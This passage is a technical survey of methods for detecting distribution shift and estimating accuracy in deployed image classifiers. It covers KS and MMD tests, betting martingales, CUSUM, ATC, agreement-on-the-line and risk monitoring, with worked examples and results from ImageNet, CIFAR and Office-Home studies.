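Suppose the developer of the photo app wants to know whether the last 100 photographs come from the same distribution as earlier ones. The developer first sets aside a reference sample of clean photographs that the classifier wasn't trained on. A classifier is usually more confident on its training images, and that difference alone could cause an alarm.

The detector next reduces each image to fewer numbers. A photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values, which is far too many for a comparison based on only 100 images. Most detectors use the classifier's features, its softmax outputs or a single score such as the MSP. A test statistic then measures how much these numbers differ between the window and the reference sample, and the detector raises an alarm if the statistic exceeds a threshold. The developer sets the threshold so that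 only 5% of clean windows trigger an alarm.

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser and colleagues tried this design on two sets of small images, CIFAR-10 and the handwritten digits of MNIST. According to Bar-Shalom and colleagues, Rabanser's team got the best results of the time by applying a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to each softmax output separately.

### The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares two samples of a single number, such as the MSP. Write F(z) for the share of images in a sample that score at most z. The statistic is the largest difference between the two shares at any z:

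KS = max over z of |F_window(z) − F_reference(z)|

If 60% of the reference photographs and 85% of the images in the window have an MSP of at most 0.9, and the difference is smaller at every other MSP, the statistic is 0.25. With a large reference sample, the statistic for a clean window of k images exceeds about 1.36/√k only 5% of the time. For a window of 100 images that threshold is 0.136, so a statistic of 0.25 triggers an alarm.

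Dadalto and colleagues use this test to turn any single-image score into a window detector. They also describe windows in which only a share β of the images has shifted. The difference between the two distributions is then proportional to β. If the lens fails 40 images into a window of 100, the remaining 60 are shifted, so β is 0.6 and a difference of 0.25 becomes 0.15 on average, barely above the threshold. Because the threshold is inversely proportional to the square root of the window size, detecting a shift in 10% of the images takes about 100 times as many images as detecting the same shift in all of them.

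A classifier with 1,000 classes has 1,000 softmax outputs, so testing each at the 5% level would give about 50 false alarms per clean window. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so each output is tested at 0.005% and the false-alarm rate for the whole window is at most 5%. This raises the threshold to about 0.230 for a window of 100, so a difference of 0.20 in one output no longer triggers an alarm, though 0.25 still does.

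### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the features at once. It needs a kernel, a function that gives the similarity of two images. Bar-Shalom and colleagues use

K(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2σ²)

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the features of the two images and σ sets the scale, based on the median distance in the data. The similarity is 1 for identical features and close to 0 for very different ones. Then

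MMD² = average similarity within the reference + average similarity within the window − 2 × average similarity between the two

If the averages are 0.40, 0.46 and 0.38, MMD² is 0.40 + 0.46 − 2 × 0.38 = 0.10. Without a shift, it would be close to zero.

Whether an MMD² of 0.10 is large depends on the data, so the detector uses a permutation test. It pools the two samples, then splits the pool at random into groups of the original sizes and recomputes MMD², repeating the split perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the splits give a value of 0.10 or more, it raises an alarm.

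MMD takes a lot of computation because it compares pairs of images. A reference sample of 49,000 images has about 1.2 billion pairs, so Bar-Shalom and colleagues limit the reference sample to 1,000 images for MMD. MMD therefore has less information than the KS test in their comparison.

### Windows of 10 to 1,000 ImageNet photographs

Bar-Shalom and colleagues also propose a detector based on the classifier's confidence, which they measure with the entropy of the softmax outputs, −Σ p log p. Entropy is 0 when one class gets all the probability and highest when every class gets the same. For the class outputs 4, 2 and 1 used earlier, the entropy is 0.52, and the maximum for three classes is 1.10.

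One detector sets about ten confidence cut-offs and uses the reference sample to estimate what share of clean images should pass each one. For example, if 40% of clean images should pass a strict cut-off but only 28% of the images in the window do, the shortfall is about 12 percentage points. The detector averages the shortfalls over all the cut-offs and raises an alarm if the average is significantly above zero. It is fast because it doesn't need the reference images again once it has estimated the expected shares. With a simulated reference sample of a million images, one check took about 0.0005 seconds, compared with 95 seconds for the KS test on the softmax outputs.

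To compare the detectors, Bar-Shalom and colleagues randomly split ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs into a reference sample of 49,000 and a test set of 1,000, and repeated this 15 times. They tested three networks and windows of 10 to 1,000 images. The shifts included noise, rotation, zooming out and adversarial changes, which are tiny alterations computed to mislead the network. They also used two sets of natural images that other researchers had chosen to be difficult. ImageNet-A contains known objects that a ResNet-50 mislabels, and ImageNet-O contains unknown objects that it gives a known label with high confidence.

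The table summarises the results for ResNet-50 over all the shifts. Each entry is an AUROC in percent, with whole windows as the examples.

| Detector | 10 images | 50 images | 200 images | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS test on softmax outputs | 61 | 87 | 94 | 100 |
| KS test on features | 72 | 81 | 76 | 86 |
| MMD on softmax outputs | 54 | 73 | 79 | 85 |
| MMD on features | 75 | 87 | 83 | 83 |
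| Average MSP | 56 | 71 | 84 | 88 |
| Confidence cut-offs | 78 | 95 | 97 | 100 |

The new detector's advantage is largest for small windows. With 1,000 images, the older KS test on the softmax outputs does just as well. The new detector's results were similar on the other two networks, with an AUROC of 94% at 50 images for both.

The average hides large differences between shifts:

| Shift | KS on softmax outputs (100 / 1,000 images) | KS on features (100 / 1,000 images) | Average MSP (100 / 1,000 images) |
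|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| ImageNet-O | 99 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 56 / 42 |
| Adversarial change that costs 5.2 points of accuracy | 72 / 100 | 41 / 71 | 54 / 72 |
| Zooming out to 90%, which costs 1.8 points of accuracy | 71 / 100 | 46 / 41 | 52 / 84 |

The average MSP doesn't separate ImageNet-O from clean photographs even with 1,000 images, probably because ImageNet-O was built from pictures that the classifier labels with high confidence. The KS test on the features easily detects ImageNet-O but misses the slight zoom. Saying that a detector "needs 100 images" is therefore meaningful only for a specific shift.

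Individual entries in the second table are also imprecise. If each of the 15 splits supplied one clean and one shifted window, a detector that guesses at random would get an AUROC between about 29% and 71% in 95% of experiments, so values of 72% are hardly distinguishable from chance. Fifteen clean windows are far too few to check a false-alarm rate of 5%, because a detector with that rate would average less than one false alarm.

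The study doesn't include ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R or Office-Home. The noise and zoom it uses resemble some of ImageNet-C's corruptions, so similar window sizes may be enough for those. It provides little evidence about drawings.

### An alarm caused by the class mix

ImageNet-R has only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so a detector whose reference data covers all 1,000 can raise an alarm because of the missing classes, even if it doesn't respond to the drawings.

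If the classifier is fairly accurate, a detector can distinguish ImageNet-R from ordinary ImageNet photographs using only the predicted labels of very few images. ImageNet-R contains only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so every image in a window of ten ImageNet-R images belongs to those 200. About 20% of ordinary ImageNet photographs belong to them, so the probability that ten random ones all do is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million.

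ResNet-50 makes far fewer mistakes on ImageNet-200 than on the full validation set, so its confidence is probably higher too. A KS test on the MSP detects changes in either direction, so it could raise an alarm on ordinary photographs of the 200 classes. The detector with confidence cut-offs counts only shortfalls, so the easier classes could offset some of the confidence lost on drawings and hide the shift.

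The control for an ImageNet-R window is a window of ordinary ImageNet-200 photographs. If a detector with a 1,000-class reference raises an alarm on 95% of ImageNet-R windows and 70% of ImageNet-200 windows, most of its ImageNet-R alarms would have occurred without the renditions. Building the reference from ImageNet-200 too fixes this problem. Other ImageNet-200 photographs should then trigger an alarm in about 5% of windows, and any higher rate on ImageNet-R must come from the renditions or from something else that differs between the two sets, such as the background. The ImageNet-200 windows should also have the same class proportions as the ImageNet-R windows.

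The perfect scores on ImageNet-A need the same check, because ImageNet-A also has only 200 classes. The scores may well remain perfect after the check, since the classifier gets nearly all of the images wrong.

Detectors for streams can make this mistake too. Bar and colleagues warn that their monitor might respond to a change in class proportions by adapting the classifier unnecessarily. For future work, they suggest keeping a sample of recent images that is balanced across the predicted classes, or giving more weight to clean images from classes that have become more common. The second remedy requires an estimate of the new proportions, which is hard to get when the images have changed as well.

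### Two copies of the same photograph

A reference sample that contains the clean originals of a window's ImageNet-C images can give misleading alarm rates. For example, if the reference and an uncorrupted window contain the same 100 photographs, the KS statistic is always zero. A threshold set on such windows is also zero, so any corruption that changes the scores will trigger an alarm, even one too weak to see. The measured false-alarm rate will be 0% and the power will be 100%.

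When two clean samples of 100 contain different photographs, the statistic exceeds about 0.19 in 5% of cases. A detector would then usually miss a corruption that changes the distribution by 0.05, as it would in deployment.

Shared photographs can also make a detector look worse. If a detector measures the distance from each image to the nearest reference image, a lightly blurred copy may be so close to its clean original that the detector treats the copy as normal.

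Bar-Shalom and colleagues avoid overlap between the reference sample and the test windows by drawing the reference sample from 49,000 photographs and the windows from the other 1,000. Clean and shifted windows use the same 1,000 photographs, but this is harmless because neither overlaps with the reference sample.

### A fair game with an alarm at 20

If a developer repeats a 5% window test on 100 independent windows of a stream, the chance of at least one false alarm is 99.4%. The developer could apply the Bonferroni correction again and test each window at 0.05%, but this would raise the KS threshold for 100 images from 0.136 to 0.204 and require fixing the number of tests in advance.

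Betting martingales avoid this by accumulating evidence over the whole stream. The idea is to bet play money against the claim that nothing has shifted. Bar and colleagues apply it to a classifier's entropy. For each new image, they compute u, the share of clean images with an entropy no higher than the new one's. Without a shift, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The wealth S starts at 1 and changes with each image:

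new S = old S × [1 + ε(u − 0.5)]

The method must set the stake ε, between −2 and 2, before the image arrives. A positive stake is a bet that the entropy will be high. With a stake of 1, an image with u = 0.9 multiplies the wealth by 1.4, and one with u = 0.3 multiplies it by 0.8. Without a shift, u averages 0.5, so the wealth is a martingale, meaning it stays the same on average whatever the stake.

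If nothing has shifted, the monitor's wealth is a non-negative martingale that starts at 1, and Ville's inequality states that it has a probability of at most α of ever reaching 1/α. A monitor that raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 20 therefore has a false-alarm probability of at most 5%, however long it runs. This is because a fair game can't raise a player's expected wealth above the initial 1. If the player stops on reaching 20, the expected final wealth is at least 20 times the probability of reaching 20, so that probability is at most 1/20.

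If blur pushed every image to u = 0.9, a stake of 1 would bring the wealth to 20.7 after nine images. Real images vary, so detection takes longer. A stricter 1% bound requires a wealth of 100, which would take 14 images at u = 0.9, only five more.

The right stake depends on the shift, which isn't known in advance, so Bar and colleagues adjust the stake after each image in the direction that would have won more on that image. On clean ImageNet photographs, the stake stays near zero.

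### ImageNet-C as a stream

Bar and colleagues use this monitor to adapt a classifier during deployment. They build streams of 15,000 images from ImageNet-C by taking 1,000 random images of each corruption type at one severity and joining them end to end. Each photograph appears in only one corrupted version. In other streams, the corruption type stays the same and the severity changes every 1,000 images, from 1 up to 5 and back down.

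The main results are about accuracy. When all images have the same type of corruption at severity 5, adaptation raises the average accuracy of a vision transformer from 51.7% to 67.4%, and that of a ResNet-50 from 31.4% to 38.9%. The best competing method reaches 64.1% with the transformer and 38.6% with the ResNet-50.

There is less evidence about detection. In one example with a ResNet-50, the wealth, which measures the evidence of a shift, grows strongly under the mildest brightness change (severity 1). It grows less when the classifier adapts, because adaptation pushes the entropies back towards their usual values. An operator who monitors the adapted classifier may therefore see the wealth level off even though the images are still as bright as before.

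Bar and colleagues also use Office-Home, but for domain adaptation. Their summary of those experiments again reports accuracy, so the experiments don't show how quickly a monitor detects a change from, say, Product to Clipart images.

### Ranking new images against a few clean ones

The bets are exactly fair only if the developer knows the true distribution of entropies on clean images. In practice, the developer estimates it from a sample and uses the same sample for every new image. If that sample happens to contain unusually low entropies, the entropies of many ordinary images will look suspiciously high.

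An older type of martingale adds each new image to the reference sample. This keeps the bets fair, meaning that the martingale's expected value doesn't grow when there is no shift. After a shift, however, the reference sample fills up with shifted images, and new ones start to look normal. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, keep the reference sample fixed and correct the odds to make the bets fair.

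With n clean images, a new image can take n + 1 possible ranks, from below all of them to above all of them. Let N be the number of earlier images in the stream that took a given rank. If nothing has shifted, the probability that image number t takes that rank is

(1 + N) / (n + t)

If there is no shift, the first new image has a 1/21 probability of scoring higher than all 20 images in a clean sample. If it does, the probability for the second rises to 2/22, because the clean sample may lack high scores. The probability that the first three new images all rank above the clean images is 1/21 × 2/22 × 3/23, or about 0.06%. Treating the ranks as independent gives 0.01%, which overstates the evidence for a shift by a factor of about five.

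Kuang and Xia tested three versions: "order", which bets that the scores have moved up or down; "dispersion", which bets that they have spread out or drawn together; and a portfolio, which splits the initial wealth equally between the two. In simulations where the scores spread out evenly in both directions, order almost never detected the change within 1,000 observations, while dispersion and the portfolio almost always did.

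The image experiment used the entropy of predictions from a small network, ResNet-20, on CIFAR-10-C at severity 5. Each trial had 20, 30 or 50 clean images as the reference and a stream of 5,000 corrupted images made from other photographs. There were 150 trials for each reference size, with ten random splits for each of the 15 corruption types. The table shows how many images had to arrive before 80% of the trials raised an alarm, with a false-alarm bound of 5%.

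| Method | 20 clean images | 30 clean images | 50 clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | 28 | 23 | 20 |
| Portfolio | 40 | 28 | 26 |
| Growing reference sample | 176 | 61 | 40 |
| CCTM | More than 5,000 | 3,757 | 94 |

CCTM, another recent martingale with a fixed reference sample, allows for sampling error with a margin around the estimated distribution. At the setting used here, the margin for 20 clean images is about 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, which leaves little evidence to bet on. The margin shrinks as the sample grows. With 1,000 reference values in simulated data, order needed only 10% to 23% fewer observations than CCTM. The large differences in the table therefore matter mainly to developers with very few clean images, and a developer who can use ImageNet's validation set has 50,000.

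A small reference sample also limits the power of any detector. Even an endless stream, which reveals the new distribution perfectly, adds no information about the old one. Kuang and Xia prove that power stays below 100% even for a simple change in the average of normally distributed scores. By their formula, with 20 clean values and a change of half a standard deviation, no method that keeps its 5% bound for every possible distribution can have a power above about 72%, however long it runs. With 50 clean values, the limit is 97%.

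Tied scores can also cause false alarms. Kuang and Xia ran CCTM on a score with only two possible values and no shift, and it raised a false alarm in all 5,000 runs. Order, which breaks ties at random, raised one in 3.4% of runs. Image scores can have many ties too, for instance when a computer rounds very high MSPs to exactly 1.

### LargeMonitor on ImageNet-R

A stream made from ImageNet-R can test whether a detector notices new classes rather than whether it notices drawings. *LargeMonitor* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) divides ImageNet-R into blocks with different classes. Every picture in the stream is a rendition, so the change at each boundary is from one set of classes to another.

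Their detector doesn't depend on the classifier. It passes each batch through a frozen DINOv3 network and computes how similarly the features vary in the batch and in a buffer of recent images. A method called CUSUM (cumulative sum) then adds up drops in this similarity C:

new S = max(0, old S + usual C − current C − slack)

The slack keeps small fluctuations from adding up. Suppose C is usually 0.80, the slack is 0.01 and the alarm threshold is 0.12. If C drops to 0.74, each batch adds 0.05 (the drop minus the slack), and the third batch triggers the alarm. The detector then resets and learns a new baseline. Unlike the wealth threshold of 20, this threshold provides no bound on false alarms.

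Yuan and colleagues report "cumulative regret", a total of detection errors that they don't define precisely. On the ImageNet-R stream, four DINOv3 networks of different sizes all reach a regret of zero at a suitable threshold. At a threshold four times as high, their regret is between 11 and 24. On CORe50, where the objects stay the same and the surroundings change, only the largest network reaches zero. CORe50 is closer to covariate shift, so its result is more relevant to drawings or blur. The paper gives no false-alarm rates, which makes these results hard to compare with those of the betting methods.

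Another stream from Yuan and colleagues does include changes of style. Its ten blocks alternate between small photographs from Tiny-ImageNet, ImageNet-R images and corrupted images, and they report that the detector found every boundary. Five of the nine boundaries change only the type of picture. The other four count as "new class", but they also switch from renditions or corrupted images back to clean photographs, so an alarm there could come from the change of style, the new classes or both.

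### When the shift begins

In many stream experiments, CIFAR-10-C corruption starts suddenly and stays at one severity. Kuang and Xia's image streams are corrupted from the first image, and the results above are for the highest severity. This is the easiest case for a stream detector, because there are no clean images beforehand on which it could raise a false alarm, and the corruption is as severe as the dataset allows.

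Their simulations with normally distributed numbers show how much the quiet period matters. In each row of the next table, the average jumps by two standard deviations. Each delay is the number of observations after the change by which 80% of runs had raised an alarm, excluding runs that raised a false alarm before the change.

| Start of the shift | Delay, order | Delay, CCTM |
|---|---|---|
| Observation 1 | 11 | 13 |
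| Observation 200 | 27 | 34 |
| Observation 600 | 43 | 55 |
| Observation 4,000 | 113 | 147 |

A change that begins after 4,000 observations takes ten times as long to detect as the same change at the start. One reason is that the detector adjusts its stakes more slowly after a long run of data. A delay of 20 images on a stream corrupted from the start therefore doesn't show how quickly a monitor that has been running for months would detect the same corruption.

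Gradual changes also take longer to detect. In another simulation, the average rose by 0.015 standard deviations per observation, and the order-based test needed 68 observations to reach 80% detection. By then the average had risen by about one standard deviation. A sudden change of that size took 24 observations to detect at the same rate.

ImageNet-C could be used for harder tests. An experimenter could start with several thousand clean photographs, then raise the corruption severity from 1 to 5, as Bar and colleagues do for adaptation, and record the detection delay at each level. The guarantees of betting-based detectors assume that images are independent, which is true if the experimenter shuffles the photographs but may not be true of images from a real camera.

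False-alarm rates are harder to measure because doing so requires many clean streams. Estimating a rate of 5% to within two percentage points takes about 460 independent streams. Dividing ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs among that many streams would leave only about 110 per stream and none for the reference sample. Kuang and Xia instead check their false-alarm rates on simulated numbers, using 10,000 streams of 20,000 observations each, and find no rate above 5%.

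## Does an alarm mean that accuracy has fallen?

An alarm from a shift detector doesn't necessarily mean that the classifier has become less accurate. The detector compares images, or numbers computed from them, but accuracy also depends on the correct labels. Most operators want to know about harmful shifts, which lower accuracy by more than a chosen tolerance, such as five percentage points. To recognise a harmful shift, they need either correct labels for some of the new images or an assumption about when the classifier makes mistakes.

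### Large windows and small subgroups

Suppose the phones that supply the photo app start taking slightly brighter pictures. Accuracy falls by half a percentage point, and the KS statistic for the MSP, measured on unlimited data, would be 0.02. With a window of 100 images, the KS threshold is 0.136, so the test will hardly ever raise an alarm. With 10,000 images, the threshold drops to 0.0136, and the test will usually raise one. With enough images, the test detects any change in the distribution of the MSP, even one caused by pictures becoming easier to classify.

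A detector can raise an alarm when accuracy has fallen only slightly. In Bar-Shalom and colleagues' experiment, a slight zoom lowered accuracy by only 1.8 points but was easy to detect with 1,000 images.

Suppose instead that a software update ruins the pictures from one old phone model, which supplies 2% of the images. Accuracy on those pictures falls from 80% to 20%, so the app is usually wrong for owners of that phone, but overall accuracy falls by only 1.2 points. The other 98% of the images are the same as before, so the KS statistic again can't exceed 0.02 on unlimited data. An operator who sees only the statistic can't tell this failure from the harmless change in brightness.

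A harmful shift can also leave the classifier fairly confident. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) compares corrupted images with new subtypes of a known class, such as dog breeds missing from the classifier's training data. The study adjusted the strength of the ImageNet-C corruptions until a ResNet-50 lost as much accuracy on them as on the new subtypes. The corruptions lowered average confidence by 17.3 percentage points, and the new subtypes by 9.9. If individual confidence scores vary equally in both cases, a test on average confidence needs about three times as many images to detect the new subtypes as to detect the corruptions, because (17.3/9.9)² is 3.1.

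The size of a shift is also a poor guide to accuracy. Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, ranked 48 networks by their predicted accuracy on an unseen domain of Office-Home. The MMD between old and new features had a rank correlation of only 0.27 with true accuracy, where 1 is a perfect ranking. A measure based on a domain classifier, like the A-distance, had a correlation of 0.13. Banerjee and colleagues explain that such measures can't distinguish a new background from a change in the features that identify the object. The evidence is indirect, because the experiment compared networks on a single shift and didn't test how one network's accuracy varies across shifts. The true accuracies also come from a public repository, DomainBed, and may not be for exactly the same trained networks.

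### Average thresholded confidence

Label-free accuracy estimation predicts a classifier's accuracy on a set of new images without their labels. A common method is average thresholded confidence (ATC), which Garg and colleagues introduced in 2022. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, define it in two steps. The developer takes labelled validation images from the old distribution and chooses a threshold t so that

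share of validation images with MSP above t = accuracy on the validation images

The estimated accuracy on the new images is then the share of them with an MSP above t.

The table shows ten validation photographs and ten blurred ones, sorted by MSP. In practice, the last column is unknown.

| Validation MSP | Classifier's label | Blurred MSP | Classifier's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Right | 0.96 | Right |
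| 0.97 | Right | 0.92 | Right |
| 0.95 | Right | 0.86 | Wrong |
| 0.91 | Right | 0.75 | Right |
| 0.88 | Wrong | 0.64 | Right |
| 0.84 | Right | 0.61 | Wrong |
| 0.79 | Right | 0.55 | Wrong |
| 0.66 | Right | 0.47 | Wrong |
| 0.52 | Wrong | 0.38 | Wrong |
| 0.41 | Wrong | 0.30 | Wrong |

The classifier labels seven of the ten validation photographs correctly, so seven of their MSPs must lie above the threshold. Any threshold between 0.66 and 0.79 works, such as 0.70. Four blurred photographs have an MSP above 0.70, so ATC estimates an accuracy of 40%, which is correct. ATC counts the misclassified photograph at 0.86 as right and the correctly classified one at 0.64 as wrong, but these two errors cancel.

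Averaging the confidence is simpler but less accurate here. The mean MSP falls from 79.2% on the validation photographs to 64.4% on the blurred ones, a drop of 14.8 points. The difference of confidences method subtracts this drop from the validation accuracy of 70%. This gives an estimated accuracy of 55.2% on the blurred photographs, which is 15 points too high.

ATC assumes that the same threshold balances both kinds of error on the new images. Suppose ten drawings have the same MSPs as the blurred photographs, but the classifier gets only two of them right. ATC still estimates an accuracy of 40%, when the true accuracy is 20%.

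### Agreement-on-the-line

Another method uses several networks instead of one network's confidence. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) observed in *Agreement-on-the-Line* that when the accuracies of many networks on old and new images lie on a straight line, the rates at which pairs of them agree lie on nearly the same line. Agreement is the share of images to which two networks give the same label, so measuring it requires no correct labels.

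Suppose networks A, B and C agree as follows:

| Pair | Agreement on clean photographs | Agreement on drawings |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 90% | 65% |
| B and C | 86% | 59% |
| A and C | 80% | 50% |

These points lie on the line

agreement on drawings = 1.5 × agreement on clean photographs − 70

If A has an accuracy of 84% on labelled clean photographs, the same line predicts 1.5 × 84 − 70 = 56% on drawings. (The published method rescales the percentages before fitting the line.)

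The developer can check whether the agreement rates lie on a line. If they are scattered, the method doesn't apply. If they lie on a line, the developer still has to assume that accuracy follows the same line. Baek and colleagues found this pattern across many networks and datasets but do not claim that it is universal.

### Where the estimates go wrong

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, compare accuracy estimates on ImageNet and on BREEDS, a group of datasets that sort ImageNet's classes into broader ones. Its natural shifts include subtypes missing from the training data. The table gives the average difference, in percentage points, between estimated and true accuracy, and the BREEDS rows average four datasets.

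| Test images | ATC | Average confidence | Disagreement of two networks | Blend with CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, corrupted | 2.6 | 8.1 | 7.7 | 4.8 |
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 2.5 | 5.8 | 6.3 | 2.2 |
| BREEDS, corrupted | 5.9 | 10.1 | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| BREEDS, natural shifts | 10.4 | 20.2 | 18.4 | 5.9 |

The disagreement method uses the share of images on which two networks disagree as its estimate of the error rate, without fitting a line as agreement-on-the-line does. The last column is for Li and colleagues' own method, which blends the classifier's predictions with CLIP's and checks how closely the classifier matches the blend.

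ATC's average error is 2.6 points on ImageNet-C and four times as large on the natural shifts in BREEDS. The results for new subtypes suggest that this is because corruption lowers confidence along with accuracy, while a new subtype lowers accuracy but leaves confidence higher, so too many images stay above the threshold. Adding CLIP, which was trained on a much wider range of pictures, helps most with new subtypes, but on ImageNet-C it makes the estimate worse than ATC alone.

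These averages cover two network types, several random seeds and checkpoints from different stages of training, so the error for one fully trained network could be larger or smaller.

On Office-Home, Banerjee and colleagues report an average error of 5.9 points for ATC and 4.9 for agreement-on-the-line, which used all 48 networks. They attribute the failures of confidence-based methods to large changes of style, which can leave a network confident in wrong answers. Simply ranking the networks by their accuracy on the old domains gave a correlation of 0.68 with accuracy on the new one, compared with 0.67 for agreement-on-the-line and 0.53 for ATC. Accuracy on the old domains can therefore help a developer choose a network, but it can't be used to monitor one, because it stays the same whatever images arrive.

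ATC's accuracy estimates can also be badly wrong when the domain changes. *ALSA* (Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, 2025) reports an error of 0.75 points on ImageNet-V2 but 41.55 points on Office-31, the smaller predecessor of Office-Home. An error that large makes the estimate useless for deciding whether to keep a classifier running. It is also far larger than the error Banerjee and colleagues found on Office-Home, possibly because they trained each network on three domains before testing it on the fourth. A network trained on only one domain probably lowers its confidence less when tested on another.

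Neither Li and colleagues nor Banerjee and colleagues report a separate error for ImageNet-R. The low error on natural ImageNet shifts doesn't establish the error on ImageNet-R, because those shifts include ImageNet-V2, which consists of ordinary photographs.

Deng and colleagues also find that ATC works well on ImageNet-C but, for some networks, less well on fine-grained bird photographs and ImageNet-3D. They propose measuring both confidence and how widely the predictions spread over the classes. A network that confidently labels most drawings "comic book" has high confidence but low spread. In their tests, scores that combine the two generally do best. Such a score would be misleading for the dog show, however, because the predictions there are correctly concentrated on terriers.

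### Estimates that err on the safe side

The average error also doesn't show whether estimates are too high or too low. This matters to an operator because an overestimate can keep a failing classifier in use. Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, pool results from several datasets, including Office-Home. For networks trained without a method to make the domains look alike, ATC's average error was 6.6 points. It overestimated accuracy in 71% of cases, by an average of 8.2 points.

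A worst-case bound on accuracy is safer. The developer trains a second classifier, called a critic, to agree with the deployed classifier on old images and disagree with it as much as possible on new ones. Suppose the deployed classifier is 80% accurate on old images, and the critic disagrees with it on 3% of old images and 25% of new ones. The method subtracts the 22-point difference from 80%, which gives a lower bound of about 58% for accuracy on the new images, minus an allowance for sampling error.

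The critic searches for the most damaging set of labels that still fits the old images. The real labels are unlikely to be worse, so the accuracy under the critic's labels serves as a lower bound. Mishra and Liu make these labels less pessimistic for new images that resemble old ones. When the critic worked from the classifier's outputs, true accuracy was at or above the bound in 93% of cases. The bound was 11.9 points away from true accuracy on average, nearly twice as far as ATC's estimate. With a tolerance of five points, the bound would often flag a harmless shift as possibly harmful.

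### Identical images, different labels

No method can estimate accuracy for every possible shift without labels, because the same images can have different correct labels. For example, Office-Home has separate categories for monitors and televisions. Suppose two shops, one selling monitors and the other televisions, send a classifier identical pictures of flat screens, and it labels them all "monitor". Its accuracy is 100% for the first shop and 0% for the second. A method that receives only the images and the classifier's outputs has the same information in both cases, so it must give the same estimate. An estimate of 50% is wrong by 50 points for both shops, and any other estimate is further off for one of them.

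If the accuracy could be either a or b given the same unlabelled images, any estimate made from those images is wrong by at least |a − b|/2 in one of the two cases. More unlabelled images or a larger network won't help, because the missing information is in the labels.

If the correct labels stay the same, as covariate shift assumes, the developer can sometimes estimate the new accuracy from the validation set. For example, if the new photographs are only slightly brighter, the developer can give more weight to the brighter validation photographs and recompute the accuracy. But if the validation set contains no charcoal drawings, it provides no evidence about which drawings the classifier gets right. Estimating accuracy on the drawings requires a further assumption, such as ATC's assumption about confidence.

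Mishra and Liu's formula for the critic's bound makes this gap explicit by including a term for how far the two domains' correct labelling rules conflict. Calculating this term requires labels from the new domain. Mishra and Liu set it to zero by assuming that both domains follow the same rule. This assumption is reasonable for a drawn dog but wrong for the two shops, which follow different labelling rules.

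### Raising an alarm only for harm

Risk monitoring avoids this limit by using correct labels for some of the new images. "Risk" means the average loss, which can be the error rate. Podkopaev and Ramdas introduced the method in 2021, and Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) describe and extend it in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*.

Before deployment, the operator measures the error on labelled clean images and computes an upper bound U₀ on the true rate. During deployment, the operator keeps computing a lower bound Lₜ on the average error up to time t. The monitor raises an alarm when

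Lₜ > U₀ + tolerance

If both bounds hold and the true average error is within the tolerance, Lₜ can't exceed the right-hand side, so a false alarm can happen only if at least one bound fails. If the clean bound has at most a 5% chance of failing and the deployment bound has at most a 20% chance of ever failing, the chance of a false alarm over the whole run is at most 25%.

Suppose the classifier mislabels 24% of 1,000 clean images. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages, adds √(ln 20 / 2,000), or 3.9 points, so U₀ is 27.9% at the 5% level. With a tolerance of five points, the lower bound on the error after a shift has to exceed 32.9%. If the observed error after the shift is 40%, a single check at the 5% level needs about 300 labelled images to confirm that the error has risen by more than the tolerance. A bound that holds at every moment, as in the betting methods for streams,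 needs more labelled images.

The average covers the entire run, so a long period of low error delays the alarm. If the error is 24% for 3,000 images and then jumps to 44%, even the true average takes another 1,000 images to exceed 29%. If the jump comes after 9,000 images, it takes another 3,000. The method suits lasting deterioration better than sudden failure. Zhang, Cai and colleagues mention other monitors that test the current error instead.

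### Replacing most of the labels

Schirmer and colleagues (2025) monitor risk without labels from deployment, including for classifiers that adapt as they run. According to Zhang, Cai and colleagues, this requires hard-to-check assumptions about the error rates of the models that supply the missing labels.

Prediction-powered risk monitoring needs only a few correct labels and lets another network label the remaining images. The operator uses the correctly labelled images to remove the bias from that network's mistakes:

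estimated error = disagreement on unlabelled images + true error on labelled images − disagreement on labelled images

"Disagreement" is the share of images on which the classifier and the other network give different labels. If disagreement is 30% on 1,500 unlabelled images and 28% on 100 labelled ones, and the classifier's true error on the labelled ones is 36%, the estimated error is 30 + 36 − 28 = 38%. The two disagreement rates cancel on average, so the estimate is unbiased even if the other network is poor, though a good network makes it less noisy. The full method multiplies both disagreement terms by a weight, which it learns from past data and lowers if the other network's labels don't make the estimate less noisy.

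Zhang, Cai and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10-C with a 32-layer ResNet, using a much deeper network to supply extra labels. They slowly increased Gaussian noise from none to severity 2. The monitor received one labelled and 15 unlabelled images at each step. The false-alarm bound was 25%. The true average error exceeded the tolerance at step 600.

| Monitor | Alarm (time step) |
|---|---|
| Prediction-powered | About 760 |
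| Correct labels only | About 800 |
| No labels (Schirmer and colleagues) | None during the experiment |

The extra network made the alarm come about 40 steps earlier, which also reduced the number of labels needed by 40. The gain is modest, because both monitors still took more than 150 steps to raise an alarm after the error crossed the limit. In a variant, the deployed classifier supplied the extra labels itself, and the loss was the squared error of its probabilities. The alarms came at about steps 760 and 790, so a second network isn't essential.

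The experiment used small images and mild noise, which is the kind of shift where confidence is most informative. It provides no evidence about drawings or Office-Home's domains. Its 25% bound is also much looser than the usual 5%, and a stricter bound would delay every alarm.

| Method | Labels for new images | Other networks | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATC | None | None | The old confidence threshold still matches accuracy |
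| Agreement-on-the-line | None | Several | Accuracy and agreement follow the same line |
| Critic's bound | None | A critic, which the developer trains on old and new images | The real labels are no worse than the critic's |
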